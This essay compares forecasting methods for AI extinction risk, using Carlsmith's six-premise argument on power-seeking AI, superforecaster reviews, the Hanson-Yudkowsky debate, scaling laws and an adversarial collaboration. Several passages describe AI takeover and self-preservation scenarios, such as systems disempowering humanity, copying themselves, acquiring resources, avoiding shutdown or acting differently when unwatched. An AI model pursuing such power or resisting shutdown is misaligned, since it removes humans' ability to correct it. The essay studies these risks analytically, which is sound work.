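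He also argues that successful prediction systems in finance, software and politics combine several models and keep any one from dominating when it contradicts the rest. If one model in such a system differed from the others by a factor of ten billion, the cause would most likely be a coding error. This is good evidence for combining models, but it comes from fields where people can find out which combinations work. *Combining Models for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*, a Federal Reserve discussion paper, says that no model is "right" but that comparing predictions with events shows which ones are worse. Forecasters can't make that comparison for human extinction, so they have to weight the models by judgment.

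Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, proposed a similar procedure for forecasting. He was responding to Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for years about AI and disagreed over how to predict things without close precedents. Hanson preferred categories that had already proved useful on familiar problems. Yudkowsky complained that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of similar cases and gets a different answer. He also thought the answers were too precise, and didn't believe, for example, that anyone could know the next major growth mode would have a doubling time of between a month and a year.

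Muehlhauser's solution is to use several sets of similar cases, weight them by relevance, and then adjust the result with an inside view. In his example, online reviews, a friend's opinion and a diner's usual tastes together give a good prediction of whether the diner will like a restaurant, until the diner eats a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet for an hour. Knowing how the fruit works then justifies overriding the prediction. He does not work out a forecast for AI. The adjustment would probably revive much of the original dispute, because people disagree about how well anyone understands the mechanism.

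Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee whom Karnofsky credits with a related idea, came to it partly by thinking about AI. He had spent a long time looking for one relatively strong argument for or against making AI risk a priority for donors. Any such argument depended on questions such as what kind of AI people would build by default, and his opinion kept changing as he learned more. He noticed that people whose views held up better seemed to rely on many weak arguments instead.

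Sinick's worked example, also from 2013, was about whether studying a quantitative subject raises a person's earnings. He gave six weak reasons to think it does and a counterargument to each. If the counterarguments are independent and each has a 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. He admitted that they overlapped and settled on roughly 90% confidence in the claim.

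A reader objected that weak arguments are easy to find for a conclusion one already likes. Sinick suggested asking opponents for their arguments too, which helps if they supply them in good faith. But someone who averages a dozen arguments about AI will change their mind less often even if the average is far from the truth.

### What averaging guarantees

The algebraic part of the case concerns the squared error behind the Brier score. Suppose several forecasters give probabilities *pᵢ* for the same event, with average *m* and outcome *y* (1 or 0). Each forecaster's error splits into two parts:

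*pᵢ* − *y* = (*pᵢ* − *m*) + (*m* − *y*)

Squaring both sides gives

(*pᵢ* − *y*)² = (*pᵢ* − *m*)² + 2(*pᵢ* − *m*)(*m* − *y*) + (*m* − *y*)²

Now take the average over all the forecasters. The middle term disappears, because the deviations from an average always add up to zero. The first term on the right becomes the variance of the forecasts. Rearranging gives

(*m* − *y*)² = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

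So the averaged forecast always scores better than its members do on average, unless they all agree, and the improvement exactly equals their disagreement. The next table shows this, in rounded figures, for three forecasts of 5%, 10% and 80%, whose average is 31.7%.

| Squared error | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 5% | 0.903 | 0.003 |
| Forecast of 10% | 0.810 | 0.010 |
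| Forecast of 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Average of the three errors | 0.584 | 0.218 |
| Variance of the forecasts | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| Error of the averaged forecast | 0.467 | 0.100 |

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because on a single yes-or-no question the average can never beat its best member. The outcome is always at one end of the scale, and the average falls somewhere between the members' forecasts. Here, the averaged forecast does far worse than the 80% forecast if the event happens, and worse than the other two if it doesn't. The average can beat every member over many questions, since different members will be best on different ones. But whether AI causes human extinction is only one question, so whoever turns out to have been closest would have done better keeping their own forecast than averaging it with the others.

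Nobody knows in advance whose forecast is best. Of two forecasts, the one nearer to the event's real chance has the better expected Brier score. The midpoint between the 31.7% average and the 80% forecast is about 56%, so the 80% forecast has the better expected score only if the real chance is above 56%. A person would need good reasons to prefer that model to the other two.

The identity supports averaging, which isn't quite the same as supporting foxes. Karnofsky's GiveWell essay quotes Tetlock as saying that foxes can do in their heads what others would need a whole group of hedgehogs to do. If so, a reader who averages a varied group of hedgehogs should get much the same benefit. Their disagreement would even make them useful to that reader. A tournament that began in 2022 has since provided data on how much pooling helps with AI questions.

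### Carlsmith's chain of six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, breaks the case for AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. He gives each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, then multiplies the probabilities to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe. His estimate covers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power (such as scientific research or military strategy), make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

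Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's tournament team, later had superforecasters review the argument and supply their own numbers. They worked alone at first, then challenged each other's views on a shared platform. The table uses the medians of their final forecasts, from May 2023.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
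| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
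| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate | About 5%, later over 10% | 1% |

Since the result is a product, halving the probability of any one premise halves it. Raising the least likely premises to certainty increases it most. If the third or fifth were certain, Carlsmith's 5.1% would become 12.8%, while making the sixth certain would only raise it to 5.4%. Small errors in the same direction compound. Raising every premise by ten points, capping the last at 100%, gives 12.7%, and lowering every premise by the same amount gives 1.6%.

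When Carlsmith put in low and high probabilities for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The 5% is best understood as a rough summary of his opinions at the time, and he asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly".

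The breakdown is more informative than the total because it shows where the superforecasters disagree with Carlsmith. They thought the first three premises were more likely than he did, and the product of those probabilities is 42% for them and 21% for him. For the last three premises, the product is 0.5% for them and 25% for him, a difference of nearly fifty times. On these numbers, the superforecasters mostly doubted that the failures would become enormous and then uncorrectable. They were not especially sceptical that people will build powerful AI or that making it safe will be hard.

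Part of the gap comes from the last premise, which Carlsmith thinks is largely a question of ethics. But if the superforecasters had given that premise his 95% instead of their 40%, the product of their estimates would still be only 0.5%. He moved only somewhat towards their view, because their written arguments hadn't persuaded him and their record on long-range questions was less proven. Both reasons are fair, although the second applies to everyone who answers such questions.

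Carlsmith uses a single chain, but he tries to correct for the weaknesses of sequence thinking by drawing on considerations from outside it. He has a general sense that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses AI with are already worried about it. He says he "hazily" included both in his probabilities. Readers can't see how much they changed each number, so the chain loses some of the transparency that makes it useful.

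### Many routes to the same outcome

The best-known objection to multiplying the probabilities of steps is that it makes catastrophe look too unlikely. People may hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so every extra premise lowers the product. They may also fail to take the earlier premises fully into account when estimating the later ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that governments are bad at coordinating. If they are, two later premises each have a 90% chance of being true, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. Each premise has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But the chance that both are true is half of 0.9² plus half of 0.1², which is 41%. If the first premise is true, governments are probably bad at coordinating, which makes the second much more likely.

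MIRI's Nate Soares raised the problem in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). He used a version of the argument that Carlsmith had shortened to three premises as a check. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 5%, while Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of the bias against high probabilities.

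The shorter version gave Carlsmith the same answer as the longer one, so the number of steps doesn't seem to explain why his estimate was low. He admits that the check is weak, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. But Soares also thinks the gap between 5% and 77% reflects real disagreement about AI. He thinks a sufficiently advanced system could gain a decisive advantage over humanity through superior thinking alone, for instance by designing tiny machines that kill everyone at once. Someone who believes this will give the premises high probabilities however many there are.

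The superforecasters' direct estimate of 1% was about five times the product of their medians, which is weak evidence of the bias that Soares described. It is weak because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' individual products, even if every forecaster is consistent.

A related objection is that catastrophe could come about in many ways. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's argument, in which six conditions must all hold for catastrophe, with a 2022 post by Soares, in which any one of several conditions is enough. The difference can be large. Five independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each give a total probability of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

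Real routes to disaster are unlikely to be independent, though. If all of them require powerful AI systems, and there is a 65% chance that anyone can build those by 2070, the total probability of disaster by then cannot exceed 65%, however many routes there are. Carlsmith's chain also covers more than one route. Its fourth premise is about "some" deployed systems and its fifth is about their combined effect, so the 5% includes every scenario in which any group of these systems takes over.

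The chain leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. Carlsmith mentions that someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, and that a system lacking one of the three properties might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for these. Critics are therefore right that his product is a lower limit, but those who want a much higher total have to show that the omitted routes are likely, not just list them.

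Eli Lifland, the forecaster who helped write *AI 2027*, objected to the framing of the question. He thinks people should ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over, because it is easy to forget how many developers would have to avoid disaster. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of keeping their systems safe, the chance that all ten succeeded would be only 35%. Carlsmith replied that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in many other problems, such as people misusing safe AI.

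Lifland, who has an excellent forecasting record himself, gave the six premises probabilities of 65%, 90%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, which multiply to 30%. That is six times Carlsmith's original result and thirty times the superforecasters' overall estimate. The six-step format may push people towards low estimates, but it doesn't always produce them.

### When combining models helps less

Averaging helps less when the models share an assumption. Suppose each model's error has the same variance, and any two models' errors have a correlation of *r*. With *n* models, the variance of the average's error is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n* times the variance for a single model. Six models with uncorrelated errors reduce the variance to 17% of the original. If the correlation is 0.7, six models reduce it only to 75%, and a thousand models only to 70%. Averaging therefore did little to protect Ajeya Cotra's timing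 forecast from error, because its six estimates shared a premise.

Sinick gave an example of how hard a shared cause can be to notice. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues are enthusiastic, talented people are joining, and the business looks good. All four signs could come from the same bubble. Similarly, someone forming an opinion about AI might count a survey of researchers, the forecasts of AI companies and the judgment of well-informed friends as three independent sources, when all three are reacting to the same recent results. Sceptics can make the same mistake if their sources all repeat one argument about the limits of current systems.

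An average of several models is less reliable when the models tend to fail together. But when the premises in a chain tend to be true together, the probability that all of them are true is higher than the product of their individual probabilities. So if everything in an AI argument depends on one underlying assumption, a reader should trust an average of its models less, but cannot conclude that the catastrophe is less probable.

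How best to combine models is itself open to debate. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes a 2011 study by Monteith and colleagues, which looked at a standard statistical method that weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one. The method often did worse in tests than cruder ways of combining models, because it assumes that exactly one of them is correct. Monteith and colleagues got better results by weighting whole combinations of models. This probably matters for AI, where models based on computing trends, the spread of technology through the economy and the difficulty of controlling AI could all be partly correct.

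The averaging identity doesn't support Karnofsky's limit on uncertain models, so the limit needs a separate defence. If someone decides that the 80% forecast in the earlier example is too speculative to count, they will average the other two and get 7.5%. That does better in expectation than the full average of 31.7% only if the event's real chance is below about 20%, and the forecasters disagree about whether it is. *Worked example of the framework used in "Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty"* (Karnofsky, 2014) illustrates a formal framework meant to justify the limit, but Karnofsky calls the example highly oversimplified.

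In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky claims that cluster thinking leads to "better decisions" and specifically not to "correct beliefs". The cluster thinker who chose the vaccines never had to decide how likely it is that people will settle in space. Similarly, a foundation could fund AI safety research because several perspectives favour it, without deciding on a probability of extinction. A commentator who weighs several perspectives and then announces a 10% chance of extinction is using the method for a purpose Karnofsky did not defend.

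Karnofsky trusts cluster thinking more for final decisions, but he thinks the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking. Other people can see which step of a chain they dispute, and the chain can lead to true conclusions that conventional opinion would have ruled out. He at first dismissed some arguments about global catastrophic risks as naive chains of logic, but later decided that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had realised. He also thinks sequence thinking often seems necessary for the deep understanding people need to predict well in radically unfamiliar situations, where patterns from familiar cases are little help.

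## Why a new technology may reward one deep causal model

Combining models only helps if some of them are good. For a technology with no close precedent, a person may have one model of how the technology works and several loose comparisons with the past. Averaging their forecasts could then replace the only good forecast with a worse one. In the earlier example of forecasts of 5%, 10% and 80%, suppose the model that gives 80% has the mechanism right and the event does have an 80% chance. Averaging lowers the forecast to 31.7%.

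In the GiveWell essay, Karnofsky concedes that sequence thinking may be necessary in unfamiliar situations. He says people who rely on it often start with a worse grasp of a new subject and ask naive questions, but eventually understand it more deeply. People who rely on cluster thinking often have reasonable beliefs about a subject they barely know, but improve less as they study it. He also warns that although new ideas often contain an important insight, a given one is unlikely to be right in its current form.

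### Which past cases count as similar

An outside view starts from a base rate, which is how often something happened in similar cases. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) agrees that this works well for ordinary projects. For example, people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they picture where and how they will shop. This Christmas resembles past ones about as much as they resemble each other. He expects base rates to do worse when a new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from each other, and he takes the variety of comparisons proposed for self-improving AI as a sign of this problem.

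| Who made the comparison | Past cases | What they suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | Switches to faster economic growth, such as farming and industry | Another switch, after which the economy doubles every week to month |
| Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist | Moore's law | Computing keeps improving along the same curve |
| A participant in an online discussion | Beliefs that a new world is coming | Nothing happens, since such beliefs have a "0% success rate" |
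| Yudkowsky | The origins of life and of human intelligence | A bigger break than any economic one |

The answer here depends mostly on what AI is compared with, and choosing a comparison requires some view of why AI matters. Someone who compares it with farming and industry probably thinks it matters because it speeds up production, while someone who compares it with the origin of human intelligence probably thinks it matters because it is a new kind of designer. Each base rate therefore depends on a causal model, usually an unwritten one.

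Yudkowsky admits that people disagree about causal models too. But he says he at least knows how to continue that argument, by examining the proposed causes and checking them against the evidence, whereas two people with different comparison cases can only repeat themselves. That seems too pessimistic about comparison cases, since the two people could average several sets of cases, as Luke Muehlhauser suggested, or check which set would have best predicted earlier changes. With so few cases, though, neither approach would settle much.

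The political research also gives a reason to distrust anyone who says their subject is too new for base rates. A good enough causal model of the Soviet Union would have shown how unstable it was. But the experts Tetlock studied knew a lot about the causes of political change, and on average they still predicted worse than a crude rule that the recent past would continue.

### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

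In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at length on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one project's AI could improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, also list a live debate in June 2011 and a further post by Hanson in 2014. Much of the argument was about method, and Hanson and Yudkowsky's collected posts include chapters called "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and "Whence Your Abstractions?"

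Hanson counted about four occasions in history when a much faster kind of growth began: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he pointed out that each switch took much less time than a doubling had taken in the previous era. The switch to farming took a few millennia and the switch to industry a few centuries. From this history he inferred that the next switch would be fast, but that no AI built in a basement would take over the world. His estimates of when the next switch would come varied. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he put a switch to faster growth about a century and a half away, but ten years later he thought the next one was perhaps already overdue.

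Yudkowsky's reply, set out in 2013, draws on an argument by the economist Robert Lucas. While the US Federal Reserve was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that higher inflation went with lower unemployment. When the Fed stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the trade-off shifted. Lucas concluded that a pattern can break when someone changes the behaviour that produced it, so forecasters should model the underlying causes.

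Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law, which Kurzweil had extended far past the point where a cheap computer would match a human brain. Human engineers produced that trend. If computers did the engineering, and each doubling of their speed also doubled the speed of research, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next 9 and the next 4.5. All the doublings together would never take more than 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this figure, and says he lacks the data for a numerical forecast. He infers only that progress should speed up.

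Hanson distrusted explanations built on things nobody had measured, and wrote of unfamiliar subjects that "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." He also denied that all he had done was project a trend and refuse to discuss anything else. He considered inside and outside views to be ends of a continuum, and thought the important question was how well grounded a person's concepts are. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's model, an economy of copied human minds, left out larger, faster and better-designed minds. Hanson replied that a model usually has to neglect some important factors.

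Neither method clearly won. Hanson had built his scenario around software copies of scanned human brains, but large networks trained on text came first. Yudkowsky (2021) suggests in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that his reaction to the Go program AlphaGo and the language model GPT-3 showed he had half forgotten that his arguments set only a minimum for how well AI methods would scale.

### Kokotajlo's case against the term "outside view"

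Part of the disagreement is about words. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that people should stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view". Two years earlier he had recommended using the outside view far more, but he had since heard people apply the term to extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. He listed Ajeya Cotra's timing model among both the things people call an outside view and the things they call an inside view.

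"Outside view" originally meant forecasting from the statistics of similar cases. Kokotajlo guesses that only about 20% of current uses of the term involve any such statistics, and he thinks the other methods get undeserved credit from sharing the name. This matters for judging foxes, because evidence that base rates improve forecasts doesn't support averaging methods with weights chosen by intuition. Kokotajlo says this kind of averaging is neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the forecasting tournaments.

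He also thinks the lack of precedent for AI overtaking humanity weakens the case for outside views, because base rates would be much more useful if it had happened many times. He is answering an argument many people find natural, that outside views are all anyone has because nobody has seen it happen.

Some readers thought banning the words was a roundabout way to settle a dispute about method, and that it would be better to say directly that people give loose comparisons too much weight. Another said the distinction had often helped him form more accurate beliefs, and that misuse by others was a poor reason to drop it. Kokotajlo thinks each method, including averaging, is appropriate in some situations, and he wants people to say which one they are using.

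### Several estimates of the wrong quantity

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* takes the objection further in an invented dialogue between Yudkowsky and several opponents, whose arguments he writes himself. One opponent is based on the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. Moravec extended the trend in computing and predicted that supercomputers of this speed and human-level AI would both arrive around 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive.

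Moravec forecast the growth in computing power almost perfectly. Yudkowsky explains why his date for human-level AI still failed by saying that it depends on the computing power available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need given that knowledge. Only the first can be extrapolated from a graph, and a forecaster who doesn't know both of the others can't predict the date. He draws an analogy to energy use, since a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts.

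Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's report made a similar mistake with more sophisticated quantities. Its six estimates don't reassure him, because "Doing a fundamentally wrong thing in several different ways will not save you". He is claiming more than that the estimates share errors. If he is right, the calculation should get no weight, and including it as one model among many would still distort the result.

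Another character, Humbali, keeps asking "what if you're wrong?" and says that uncertainty should move Yudkowsky towards Cotra's later dates. Yudkowsky replies that a very spread-out forecast can still make a very confident claim. In his extreme example, a forecast with a median 50,000 years away implies about a 99% chance of no human-level AI in the next thousand years. So being unsure of one's own model is no reason to move towards any particular alternative. This is a good answer to Humbali, but forecasters still have to give weight to a rival model that has evidence behind it.

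Karnofsky replied that the biological estimates are more useful for putting bounds on the date than for pinpointing it. In a comment on the dialogue, another reader defended the focus on computing power, arguing that it probably accounted for more of the progress than human labour did because it had grown by many factors of ten, while the labour devoted to AI had grown by only a few.

Yudkowsky's own position also had an inconsistency, which he let an opponent point out. He had called Cotra's method uninformative but her dates predictably too late. He answered that the method was worthless and that his own model, independently of it, implied earlier dates.

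Parts of Cotra's report have held up better than Yudkowsky's criticism suggested. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. In a later post, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says the report "nailed the scaling hypothesis" and that most of the challenges to its assumptions proved wrong, but that a date around the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". If so, Yudkowsky was right that the date was too late. But human-level AI had not arrived when Alexander wrote, so the evidence is mostly a shift in other people's forecasts.

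### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the best-known success of a single idea in AI. Under this hypothesis, neural networks will keep becoming more capable as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power, without a fundamentally new method. Amodei traces his version to 2017. That year, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported that errors in tasks such as translation and speech recognition fell along regular curves as training data grew. In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued from the history of AI that general methods that use computing power eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge.

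In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Amodei and other researchers, mostly at OpenAI, expressed the idea as a formula. They measured a model's loss *L*, which is lower when it predicts text better, and found that it fell with the computing power *C* used in training:

*L* ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 11%, because it multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A thousand times as much reduces it by about 29%. When OpenAI trained the much larger GPT-3 later that year, its loss fell roughly as the trend predicted.

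The formula left most of the important questions open. Nobody could use it to calculate which new skills a model with 11% less loss would have. It gave no date for human-level AI, because that also depended on how much companies would spend and on whether predicting text was enough to reach it. It implied nothing about what goals an AI system would acquire.

The hypothesis did include a partial causal explanation. Predicting text well takes grammar, factual knowledge and some reasoning, so training that reduces the loss should produce those abilities, and larger networks have room for more of them. Yudkowsky adds that in 2007 researchers had no standard way to get better results from much more computing. That year's winning submission for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict people's film ratings, averaged 107 models, which he says was about the best anyone could do by adding more effort.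 Wider networks didn't help much, and deeper ones didn't work. Once researchers had solved this, they could train one larger network instead. But the 107 models were statistical programs for a single task, not rival theories about the world, so the example is weak evidence on whether an analyst should combine theories.

On balance, the scaling hypothesis was closer to a trend than to a deep causal model. Kaplan and his colleagues measured the exponent instead of deriving it, and the formula couldn't show what would happen if developers changed their methods, the weakness Lucas warned about. Yudkowsky had a much more elaborate theory of intelligence, and he doubted the trend. In 2021 he mostly suspected that the GPT design, scaled up to what Cotra treated as human size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. That suspicion is hard to score because developers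 have since changed how they train models as well as making them larger.

Scaling shows that someone can do well by sticking to one idea, but not that the idea has to be a deep explanation. People who combined models could also use scaling. Cotra, for example, gave 65% of her weight to estimates based on scaled-up neural networks.

### How quickly a fox can catch up

A person who combines models doesn't have to keep the weights fixed. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 100%. Suppose the models that gave 5%, 10% and 80% start with equal weights, and the event happens. The 80% model's new weight is

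0.80 / (0.05 + 0.10 + 0.80) = 0.84

The table continues the calculation for further events of the same kind, with each model giving the same probability every time.

| | Weight of 5% model | Weight of 10% model | Weight of 80% model | Next combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any event | 33% | 33% | 33% | 32% |
| After one event happens | 5% | 11% | 84% | 69% |
| After two events happen | 0.4% | 1.5% | 98% | 79% |
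| If the first event does not happen | 46% | 44% | 10% | 15% |

The fox soon predicts almost as well as the 80% model. Under the logarithmic score, its loss relative to that model is 0.93 on the first event, 0.15 on the second and 0.02 on the third. If the fox starts with equal weights on three models, its total loss relative to the best of them can never exceed ln 3, or about 1.10, however many questions follow.

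But almost all of that loss comes on the first question. If the first event is the one that matters, the fox forecasts 32% and has no later question on which to catch up. Human extinction is the clearest case. People can learn which model to trust before such an event only from earlier events for which the models make different predictions.

The starting weights also matter. If the fox thinks the 80% model is far-fetched and gives it only 5%, one event raises its weight to 36% and a second event raises it to 84%. A model that starts at zero stays at zero whatever happens. Karnofsky's limit on uncertain models would have a similar effect if it were permanent, but he means it to loosen as an argument becomes more robust. Successful predictions would be a good reason to loosen it.

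The calculation assumes that the probability from each model was stated in advance, which is true of few theories about AI. Yudkowsky objects to other people's trends on these grounds, because someone can always find a curve that fits after the event, even though nobody singled it out beforehand. The same objection applies to his own theory. He says that a model good enough to date human-level AI should also make bold predictions about the nearer future, but he thinks timing is too hard for him to offer such a date. His position is consistent, but it gives a fox little basis for deciding how much weight to give his theory.

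### What a successful prediction leaves unproven

People remember single-idea thinkers who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Suppose 100 people each promote a bold theory with a 5% chance of being correct. About five will be right, and a reader who later studies only those five will conclude that boldness works very well. AI has had many bold theories that failed. In 1984, Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project on the premise that machines needed a huge body of common-sense knowledge entered by hand, and it did not lead to human-level AI. Yudkowsky's dialogue includes a failure of his own. In 1999, aged 19 by his account, he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humanity, and he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He is right that one failed forecast doesn't show that nobody can do better, but a count of how often bold theories succeed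 should include it, along with the failures of people who never became famous.

Knowing a mechanism may also let someone predict what will eventually happen but not when, as Yudkowsky himself insists. He thinks human-level AI was foreseeable in 1988 because human brains show that it is possible and researchers kept making progress. He compares its date to that of a pandemic, since people could reasonably worry about one but nobody could have forecast that it would start in November 2019. The timing of nuclear weapons and aeroplanes was also hard to predict. Some people expected them decades too early, and others thought they were 50 years away when they were only two. So even if the novelty objection is correct, it gives little support to anyone who uses a single causal model to name a year.

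Success in predicting AI's abilities also doesn't confirm a claim about catastrophe. The 80% model can be split into two versions that predict the same fast progress, one in which advanced AI destroys humanity and one in which people keep control of it. Each starts with a weight of 17%, which rises to 42% when the event happens. The catastrophic version becomes much more likely relative to the slow-progress models, which is a reason to worry more. But it becomes no more likely relative to the safe version, because both assigned the event the same probability. Only an observation that the two versions predict differently, such as how a system behaves when it believes nobody is watching, could favor one over the other.

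### When each approach should do better

Combining models should work better than relying on one when many similar questions are resolved quickly and the models make different mistakes. Forecasts of next year's AI test scores or of companies' revenue come closest to meeting these conditions. A fox can still start badly on such questions, as shown by benchmark forecasts that proved too low, but each result helps the fox correct how much weight to give each model.

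A single causal model should do better when something is about to change the process behind the old trends, and when the model's supporters have already made narrower predictions that its rivals thought unlikely. It should predict the direction of a change better than its date. Outsiders must also be able to tell it from the failed theories around it before the outcome is known.

In the example, suppose one of the three forecasts is the event's real chance and, if it isn't 80%, the other two are equally likely to be right. The 80% model alone then has a better expected Brier score than the equal-weight average only if the reader is more than two-thirds sure it is right. Weighting each model by its probability of being right does better in expectation than either option, unless the reader is certain of one model or thinks all three are equally likely. The novelty objection is therefore a strong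 argument against weighting the models equally, but a much weaker one against combining them.

Neither foxes nor hedgehogs have a clear advantage in estimating the chance of extinction from AI. Foxes have no similar events to help them decide how much weight to give each theory, and a hedgehog's success on other questions supports only the parts of the theory that those questions tested. Hedgehogs could help by identifying earlier events for which their theory and its closest rivals lead to different forecasts, and giving each event a probability. Foxes could then use the results to adjust their weights before the question of extinction is settled.

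## What surveys and structured debates show about how the camps reason

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. It asked them to look for events by 2030 that would change their minds, so that their rival views could be tested before the question of extinction is settled. The participants found few such events, but they wrote down their reasons at length, which makes it possible to examine whether the two camps think differently or start from different assumptions.

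### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their views. It followed a tournament the year before in which superforecasters thought extinction from AI much less likely than AI experts did, and neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments, and the follow-up was meant partly to test this.

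The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The researchers expected the 11 "concerned" participants to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%, and found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. These participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Several had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so both groups included good forecasters.

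For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the participants argued on a private forum and had a video call with one opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants were forecasting the likelihood of human extinction, or of a collapse that would keep the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

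| Probability of AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The sceptics' forecasts hardly changed: their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six cited as a reason how seriously politicians and the public had begun to take AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. The concerned group's fall from 25% to 20% is therefore weak evidence that the sceptics persuaded anyone.

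Misunderstanding explains little of the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists closely matched the ones the other side wrote for itself. Some participants still thought their opponents had misunderstood them, and people can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength. But the lists make it unlikely that the sceptics hadn't heard the case for concern.

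It is not unusual for an adversarial collaboration to end without anyone changing sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave an answer that amounted to "it's complicated".

### Why the best crux would close only 5% of the gap

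A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes with a large expected effect on people's views, so they gave little weight to alarming events that almost certainly won't happen. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into forecasting questions.

The best question for bringing the camps together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%.

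That sounds like a failure of imagination, but probability theory makes a large number hard to reach. If *U* is the catastrophe and *C* is the crux, a consistent forecaster must have

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* given *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(*U* given not *C*)

A person's present forecast is the average of the forecasts they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so they can't expect new evidence to raise or lower it on average. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and says that a METR finding would raise that figure to 1% can't give the finding more than a 10% chance.

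An invented pair of forecasters, with numbers of roughly the right size, shows what follows.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 34% | 22% | 25% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

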